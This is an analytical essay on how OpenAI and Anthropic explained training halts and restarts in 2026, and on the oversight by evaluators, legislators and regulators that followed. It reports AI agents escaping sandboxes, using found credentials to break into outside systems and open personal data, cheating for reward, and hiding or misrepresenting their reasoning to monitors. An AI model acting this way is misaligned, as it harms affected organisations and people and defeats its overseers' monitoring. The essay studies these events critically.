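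The phrase also does not specify who "we" are. Under OpenAI's published safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. If restarts follow the same procedure, the leaders who approve them are also responsible for the company's revenue. On 26 August, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules about who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting one, but it did not name those people or say whether anyone outside management could block a restart.

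OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause. According to UA.News, the company had blocked internet access while training frontier models and begun searching for flaws that might let models escape. The ban on internet access is the best part of this justification because it directly addresses the known failures and an inspector could check it. But a model that trains without the live internet can't practise some of the tasks that customers want.

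News of the resumption came on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. On the same day, METR and Redwood said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. If they found them after the 1 October restart, OpenAI had been confident too early, or at least confident in a system that still had vulnerabilities. If they found them earlier, the company may have fixed them before restarting. Finding vulnerabilities is also the purpose of such a search, and a search that found none might have been inadequate.

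OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for setting a vague condition for restarting. When a system has just failed in an unexpected way, nobody knows what would fix it, and a precise promise made that day might turn out to be wrong. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA was written under similar uncertainty. But a company can make the condition more specific as it learns more. For example, it might promise to restart only after an outside team has spent two weeks trying to reach the internet from a training sandbox and failed. Under that rule, the findings of 23 October would have had a definite consequence.

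### What outsiders could see

OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on 21 July, the day after discovering it. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. The report was detailed and often embarrassing, especially about the alert on 27 June. In it, OpenAI volunteered, as few companies would, that its staff had looked at the problem two weeks before the attack and let it continue.

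Other disclosures took longer. The public did not learn until late August what an internal team had seen in late May. In August, OpenAI described only limited instances of agents entering other organisations' systems during the Hugging Face attack. By October, it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The October figure comes from a much broader review, so it is not evidence that OpenAI hid anything in August. Still, readers of the August report would have underestimated the problem.

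Outsiders sometimes found incidents first. The AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, which OpenAI has not confirmed. An attack leaves traces on the target's systems, so a developer has far less control over the evidence of it than over the evidence of what happens inside its own sandboxes.

For an independent account, the public depended mostly on a joint report by investigators from METR and Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's response or its planned repairs. They also could not check OpenAI's report before it was published. So nobody independent had tested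 the repairs that OpenAI gave as its reason for restarting two days later.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag in the text. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and they paraphrased the rest. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. When they complained that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data.

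Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage other developers from letting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices. They nonetheless stand by their conclusions. Their worry is justified, because a company that opens its records gets headlines about a swarm of rogue agents, while a rival with the same problem can avoid them by staying silent.

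A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. If companies refused, the commenter thought lawmakers should consider making this mandatory after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants a broader inquiry, in which investigators would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

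Such an inquiry would be too slow for deciding on a two-week pause, but a developer could restart work in stages while the inquiry continued, as OpenAI did with its smaller runs. The case for waiting is stronger for the largest run, where a mistaken diagnosis would do the most harm. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

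### A threshold set in advance

OpenAI gave its reasons for the summer halts after the danger had appeared, but its safety framework had stated some of them in advance. The framework already required safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release, once a model reached a level called Critical. For cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
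- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end, given only a broad goal.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws, on which Astra also did far better than Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

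This is a better public justification than "confident", because anyone can compare the published definition with the published findings. Reasonable experts could still disagree about how many systems count as "many". The rule for going ahead is looser, because OpenAI requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

More importantly, the threshold would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI never classified the main research model or Sol as Critical. The threshold measures what one model can do by itself, but in the July attack, hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries, with the usual safeguards off and nobody watching closely enough. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, saying on 18 August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework and covered training as well as release.

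In September, OpenAI turned to safety cases for training runs, and on 18 November it published a post on managing risk from training to deployment. A safety case for a run is harder to write than one for a finished product, because the model that might cause harm does not exist yet. The developer can argue about what it controls, such as whether the sandbox can reach the internet and how quickly staff will respond to an alert. It can also specify which results during the run would make it stop. If such a document had existed in June, the staff on call might have had to compare what they saw with a written list of those results.

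### A limit based on perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry in the essay "Perplexity and Intelligence". Developers would promise not to cross an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that capabilities might then advance faster than work on monitoring and safety. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, supported the proposal.

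Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The test takes a text the model has not seen and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually appeared. For n tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower is better. Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The log-perplexity is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, which means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

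OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 recently. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. OpenAI says that models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics at around 0.76, although the change in score looks small.

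A perplexity limit is more practical than the 2023 open letter's limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", which nobody could measure during training. A developer can measure perplexity repeatedly during pretraining and stop as the model approaches the limit, before anyone has built a product with it. The measure also works the same way whether people or AI models designed the training method, which matters if Pachocki is right about 2027.

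Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses of perplexity, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It does not measure advances made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

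The last weakness makes it difficult to choose a limit. Suppose the lowest possible log-perplexity were 0.70 (an invented figure). GPT-4 would have been 0.21 above it, and OpenAI's current models would be 0.06 above it. A further fall of 0.03 would halve the remaining distance, and Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger leaps in ability. A limit of 0.73, though close to the current level, might therefore allow models much more capable than today's.

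The third weakness, which is more serious for a safety rule, is that perplexity does not reflect the large gain in capability when models reason step by step before answering. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls the night in 2023 when early results convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of such models. The behaviour behind the July attack also grew more common during RL, after pretraining had finished, so a perplexity limit could have permitted every model involved.

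Crossing an agreed limit would therefore justify stopping to look more closely, because past falls in perplexity came with abilities nobody had predicted. But whether a particular model had crossed the limit would not establish whether it was dangerous or safe. Pachocki proposes using perplexity alongside other measurements, and the Critical threshold is an obvious candidate because it measures a harmful ability directly. A developer might also keep its score artificially poor by training less on the kind of text in the test. An inspector would need access to the model and a test text the developer had never seen to detect this.

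A common limit could reduce λ, but only if competitors accept it. OpenAI has an interest in rules that also restrain its rivals. But it also gave them a clearer view of its progress by publishing figures that developers usually keep private, a drawback Pachocki acknowledges. He wants the industry to agree on the first limit and on the milestone developers must reach before crossing it. The milestone may be harder to agree on, because monitoring has no single score that falls steadily from one model to the next.

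## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its training delay, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe. Later that year it still stopped some of its work alone, first after its models had broken into other organisations' systems and then, by its own account, without a prompting incident.

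### A reason given in advance

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, using AI Safety Levels modeled on the containment levels that biologists use for dangerous organisms. Models of the time were at Level 2. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to test for the next level during training, each time a model's effective computing power grew fourfold. It also promised to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

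Anthropic gave its reason for a pause before any pause happened, so nobody could have invented the reason to suit the occasion. American courts guard against that abuse by holding agencies to their original reasons. Anthropic also specified from the start that a pause would last until the safeguards for that level were in place. An outsider with the test results could have worked out whether Anthropic ought to stop. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, had not yet defined Level 4, and could amend the policy.

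### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic made major changes to the policy in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, the previous version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which a developer that acts responsibly alone may achieve nothing or make matters worse. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

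In terms of the earlier calculation, Anthropic was saying that λ, the share of a halt's benefit lost because others continue, can be greater than one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post illustrates the reasoning with rough numbers, giving AI an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does. On those numbers, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the 20-point gap, and a company is badly placed to estimate how much safer it is than its rivals.

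Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the argument an excuse. He pointed out that the new policy requires nothing of Anthropic before it releases a model. The company would match competitors' strong safety measures unless it had made a considerable effort and failed. It committed to doing more only if it was in the lead, and Mowshowitz added that it might change its mind again.

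Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so the collective action problem was not new. A promise to pause matters most when pausing has become difficult, and this one lapsed as competition intensified. A defender could reply that in 2023 Anthropic could reasonably hope that rivals or governments would adopt similar rules, and that a company that comes to think a promise is harmful should say so openly and drop it. Anthropic did at least publish its reason. But people could no longer rely on the old policy to predict what the company would do.

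Anthropic also used this reason for more than it covers. It applies poorly to the theft of Anthropic's models or to attacks by its agents on other people's servers, because the company can prevent most of that harm by itself. Both of Anthropic's later halts concerned dangers like these.

### The August halts

In a post on 31 August 2026, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a simulated workspace where a model attempts tasks and earns rewards.

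NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters story, reports that the company's share prospectus later described what had gone wrong. Four models had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error in tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet, although the instructions required web access to be off. In one case, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system, obtained more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal data. Anthropic notified the people affected and found no sign that the models had tried to coordinate or evade human oversight.

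Reuters described these failures as previously undisclosed. But Anthropic had already said in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and some of the failures Reuters reported are probably the same incidents.

This evidence is a direct reason to halt the external tests, since those tests had gone wrong. The reason for pausing RL is less obvious, though RL may be where a model learns to persist with a task it should abandon. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions", and thought serious preventative controls were still missing. Anthropic had tried to make its own pacing predictable under the 2023 policy.

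### Two accounts of one delay

Anthropic then postponed pretraining its next model. It disclosed and explained the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Amodei announced the delay and explained it again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading.

| | Prospectus | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | People deciding whether to buy shares | The public, legislators and other developers |
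| Where it appears | Among 93 pages of risk factors | Among the company's voluntary safety measures |
| Length | "for more than a month" | "by at least six weeks, from November to January" |
| Stated reason | Protecting the model's weights and other intellectual property from theft | Protecting the weights and improving alignment |
| Cost | Safety measures may slow progress against competitors and reduce revenue | "Very substantial" in a close race |

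A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The blog Tech Trenches compares the two documents and complains that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership. The accounts are compatible, however, since six weeks is more than a month. Some headlines were less accurate. NDTV's says that Anthropic "halts" training, but in October the run had not yet started, since by Amodei's dates it was not due to begin until November.

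The prospectus is better evidence than Amodei's essay that the delay was real. The State of AI, a newsletter, observes that risk factors are legal representations, whereas warning the public about AI had few consequences for Anthropic. An American company is liable to investors for a materially false statement in such a filing, even if the mistake was honest. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may also ask a company to substantiate its claims before it sells shares. The staff don't vouch for the answers, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy. Amodei's essay also carries some legal risk, because a listed company's executives may not knowingly or recklessly mislead investors, but that kind of violation is harder to prove.

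Legal liability is less helpful for judging how much the delay cost, because investors sue over risks that a company left out, which gives its lawyers a strong incentive to list too many. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the prospectus's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also reports that more than 80 per cent of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. That makes the warning credible, since a company like that can't postpone its next model for long without losing sales. Mowshowitz, by contrast, wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that he thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company.

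The two accounts differ most on alignment, which news reports of the prospectus do not mention as a reason for the delay. The plan may have expanded during November, or the lawyers may have included only what mattered to shareholders. Any company would protect its most valuable property from theft, whether or not it cared about the public. The alignment work is therefore the clearer sign that the company halted training for other people's benefit, but it is also the part of Amodei's explanation with the least support in the prospectus.

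### When nothing has gone wrong

Amodei wrote that the delay was not due to any incident, or to "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred". He did not claim that there had been no incidents that year.

A developer that stops after an accident can describe the failure, look for its cause and restart once it has made repairs. Outsiders can then judge whether the repairs address the failure. Without an accident, the developer has to say what standard its next model must meet, show that the model falls short, and explain how the extra time will help. An accident should not be required, because a company would then be unable to justify stopping until someone had been hurt. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA was not based on an accident, but readers could still assess it because the signatories explained how the experiments could cause harm.

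Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. The weights exist from the first day of pretraining, so a company that fears theft has to finish its security work before training, while better safeguards on the released product can wait until release. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to delay pretraining in particular. Alignment is a less direct reason, but Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is also changing its pretraining data to make models better aligned. It has to make those changes before the run begins.

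Anthropic has published some evidence that it fell short. Mathur reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considers typical of AI-assisted searches across the industry. The total doesn't show how many were serious. The company's risk report in August was more worrying. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in model capabilities. If a developer can't measure how capable its latest model is, it has reason to be cautious about building a stronger one, even if the latest model has behaved perfectly.

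The weak point is Anthropic's vague standard for ending the delay. Amodei said that the next generation required better alignment and security "than we had at that time", but he did not say how much better. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the delay will grow longer if Anthropic is "not satisfied" by January with its progress on safety and security. This condition has the same fault as OpenAI's promise to resume when it was confident, but it is slightly better because January is only the earliest date and the delay does not end automatically. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. The company could have named the attacks its servers must withstand, or at least the kind of attacker, without helping anyone break in.

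### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Amodei announced a second limit in the same essay. Once Anthropic has trained a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Staff may use the model immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei called the rule an experiment and a small first step towards preventing recursive self-improvement without any human guidance.

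The rule slows research more as AI contributes more to it. Suppose a hypothetical developer finishes a new model every 70 days, and each one makes research 10 per cent faster than it was with the previous model. Researchers have to work at the old speed during the 14-day wait, so they lose the equivalent of a little more than one day in every 70. If each new model doubled the speed of research instead, they would lose seven days in every 70. The rule would therefore hardly affect a developer whose models only help with routine coding, but it would noticeably slow one whose models do most of the research.

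In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gives estimates from a more elaborate model. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day rule throughout the period of fastest progress, he expects the rule to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the delayed run can start from better methods.

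The main purpose Amodei gave for the training delay was to have better security in place when the run begins. Lifland's figure of two or three days does not measure that, though it would be a poor result if the purpose were to slow AI down. The only purpose of the 14-day rule is to slow the cycle, so Lifland's estimates are a fair test of it. He considers the rule worth having, partly as practice.

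### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei published his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be "reckless", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports his warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. He proposed embedding evaluators at every company, having democratic governments and industry cooperate to govern the pace, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls.

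In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believed people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But he was convinced that developers had to slow down during what he called the most treacherous stretch of the journey.

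The fear of authoritarian states is a reason not to stop while China continues, but it would no longer apply if China kept an agreement to stop too. The other two reasons apply even if everyone stops. Mowshowitz would therefore like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. He presumes that Amodei would still say no. If so, Amodei should defend that view directly, because it has little to do with China.

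Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. By Amodei's own estimate, US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. They could slow down and still finish first if the remaining safety problems took less time than that to solve, but if the problems took ten years, the companies would soon use up their lead and have to either speed up or fall behind China. Lifland doubts that the problems can be solved in a year or two, even with AI helping on the research. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

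Amodei included China in his September plan, and in November he welcomed a new hotline for reporting AI incidents. Lifland objects that Amodei says little about international coordination and seems to think a domestic slowdown might be enough. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to align a very capable model, and the six-week delay doesn't show who is right.

### How small "very small" is

Amodei wrote that "with the right choices" developers can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the danger much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he says Amodei gives no reason to expect safeguards to do the same for far more capable models, and doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

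Anthropic's August report strengthens this criticism, since a company whose tests no longer detect improvements may also fail to notice when safe development has stopped being possible. The 2023 policy listed in advance the test results that would make the company pause, but the present promise to stop depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Amodei describes methods such as careful training and looking inside a model to see what it is doing, and he may be right that they will be good enough, but a reader can't tell from the essay.

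His other argument for continuing is the "Race to the Top", his term for competitors copying a responsible company's good practices. He says that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such calls, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. There is some evidence that practices spread. OpenAI matched the commitment to embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord of September, a voluntary agreement between the US government and six companies, encouraged similar steps.

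Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this makes the method a bad tradeoff, because rivals copy the leader's racing as well as its safety practices, and those practices are still far from adequate. Anthropic's commercial plans support his worry. A week after the September essay, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In a draft prospectus described in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, it called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive. Mowshowitz reads the final version as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement and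 a statement that Anthropic will do nothing alone to pace itself except host evaluators. The six-week delay is a small exception.

### Who gains

Tech Trenches suspects that the warnings serve established companies. Amodei wants Congress to turn some of these practices into law for developers at or near the frontier. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford testing, resident evaluators and waiting periods. A newcomer trying to reach the frontier would have to meet the same requirements with a fraction of the money. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that critics of the employees' letter in July made similar charges of regulatory capture and complained that an industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

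The delay partly answers that complaint, because it binds only Anthropic and so, on its own, gives competitors an advantage. The complaint is stronger against the proposed rules, but these would apply only near the frontier, so most small companies would not be covered, and few firms have enough money to approach the frontier anyway. A rule can also favour incumbents and still be necessary. Safety tests for new drugs, for example, are needed even though their cost favours established companies.

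Anthropic is also reassigning staff during the halt. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. They make up about 2 per cent of a workforce of roughly 5,300, though presumably a larger share of the people who could have built the next model. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. Before these changes, safety work used 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express.

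Anthropic's share price rose on the day of the essay, but Tech Trenches points out that a major index was adding the company at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. The rise therefore does not show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing.

### Checking a date that nobody saw

People outside Anthropic did not see the original November date and may not see pretraining begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company might have finished pretraining one group of models and be spending the time on later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the delay would require little sacrifice and mean little. Another commenter replies that an employee would expose such a public deception. That is plausible for an outright lie, which the prospectus makes even riskier. But neither the prospectus nor the threat of exposure protects the public much against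 exaggeration, because a company's plans often slip, and staff might honestly disagree about whether a run was ever going to start in November.

The 14-day rule has the same problem. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and which as capabilities work, and a better method of training a model to follow instructions could be either. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge which side of the line research falls on, but includes no commitment to have anyone log which projects used the new model, or to publish the log. The blog also criticizes Amodei using his own remark that nobody should rely on big technology companies' self-regulation as "a complete solution". He was arguing for legislation, and his remark does not imply that voluntary limits are worthless until legislation passes.

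His interim solution is embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them in September and has begun working with some. An outsider with an employee's access could look up the planned date in internal documents, watch the computing clusters and ask staff what they were doing. Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full access it promised, because even a company with nothing shameful to hide has intellectual property to protect. Full access also conflicts somewhat with the purpose of the delay, since a thief might exploit anyone who can see the weights.

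Anthropic invited researchers from the evaluator METR to review internal data and interview staff, and they worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. This is the best outside support for Amodei's claim that the pace itself has become a danger, and it does not depend on an accident having happened. But METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

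Checking the delay would require much less disclosure than that. An evaluator would only need to confirm the date in the original plan, the date pretraining began, and what the company improved in between. Anthropic could let the evaluator publish all of this after the run started, when the dates would be of little use to a competitor.

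## Legislators, regulators and courts on AI halts, 2025 to 2026

An embedded evaluator sees what the developer has agreed to show, but public bodies depend less on the developer's consent. They can question a company in front of the press, compel it to disclose information by a deadline, or forbid the work, though in 2026 they mostly asked questions.

### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model searching for answers during a test got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI said the model had not reached any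 personal health records.

OpenAI published its reasons for the summer's halts on 18 August and restarted its largest training run ten days later. Nobody had told Australians about the Medicare breach, so they could not consider it when judging either decision.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breaches in late September. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable".

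Kwon apologised before taking questions. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had not gone straight to ministers because staff thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Both answers are believable, but neither justifies the delay, since the owner of a computer system can start checking it long before anyone fully understands the break-in. Kwon conceded this. He also agreed that Medicare's operator might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, so the hearing may have happened only because the company disclosed it.

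Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. An Australian committee has little practical power to compel an executive in California to testify, and Kwon was senior enough to answer for the company. The Straits Times suggests that the main effect of Altman's absence was less publicity.

At the hearing, OpenAI made promises that outsiders can check. It said it would notify anyone affected immediately, even with partial information, and would review its agents' activity back to November 2025. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time, and that this had let it warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours the week before. OpenAI told the committee it would welcome a law making such reports mandatory. Kwon reasonably argued that OpenAI had been inventing its own standard and had done it badly, though it is easy to welcome such a law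 after a scandal.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia, a claim the committee had no way to test.

The committee could not influence OpenAI's September pause either. The company had resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, five days before the hearing, and the news did not come out until 23 October.

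US Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. The New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks on 5 October, the day before Kwon testified.

### Employees who doubt their own models

Staff at AI companies may disagree with what their executives tell a committee. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

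The sources gave two technical reasons. First, models trained with reinforcement learning get better at cheating to earn the reward as they become more capable. Second, developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If so, developers could not rely on their monitors to show that a model was safe to release.

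OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed some pretraining. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that staff have these doubts. Anthropic's reply is a good answer to employees who want to keep the best models inside the company, because an unreleased model caused the Medicare breach, but it doesn't address the concerns of those who want training to stop.

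Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell whether "many" means a tenth of the staff or half, or whether the doubters work on the models in question. Still, two dozen people are harder to dismiss than one resignation, and those who work at the two companies were criticising their own employers. The reasons are also more specific than those in the employees' open letter in July. For example, a legislator could ask either company how often its monitors have caught a model writing misleading reasoning.

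*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post from Freedom Bunker, says that by 30 November Anthropic had paused new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better. If that is right, the company had come to agree in part with its doubters, though for a different reason.

### What the law already requires

California, New York and the European Union all require disclosures from frontier AI developers. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and a report on each model's capabilities and risks. The rules differ mainly in what happens after an incident.

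| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Main target | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Models posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who hears of a serious incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |
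| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Official powers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines, and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

None of the three laws, in the EU, California and New York, requires a developer to explain a pause or lets officials order one during training. The EU comes closest, because the European Commission can take a model off the market. But the EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's worst incidents happened at that stage. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. Anthropic supported the California and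 New York laws and backs Illinois's SB 315.

California's law indirectly regulates the reasons a developer gives. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also follow its framework, so the state's attorney general can seek a fine if it breaks a promise to pause that the framework contains. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would presumably include inventing a safety reason for a delay.

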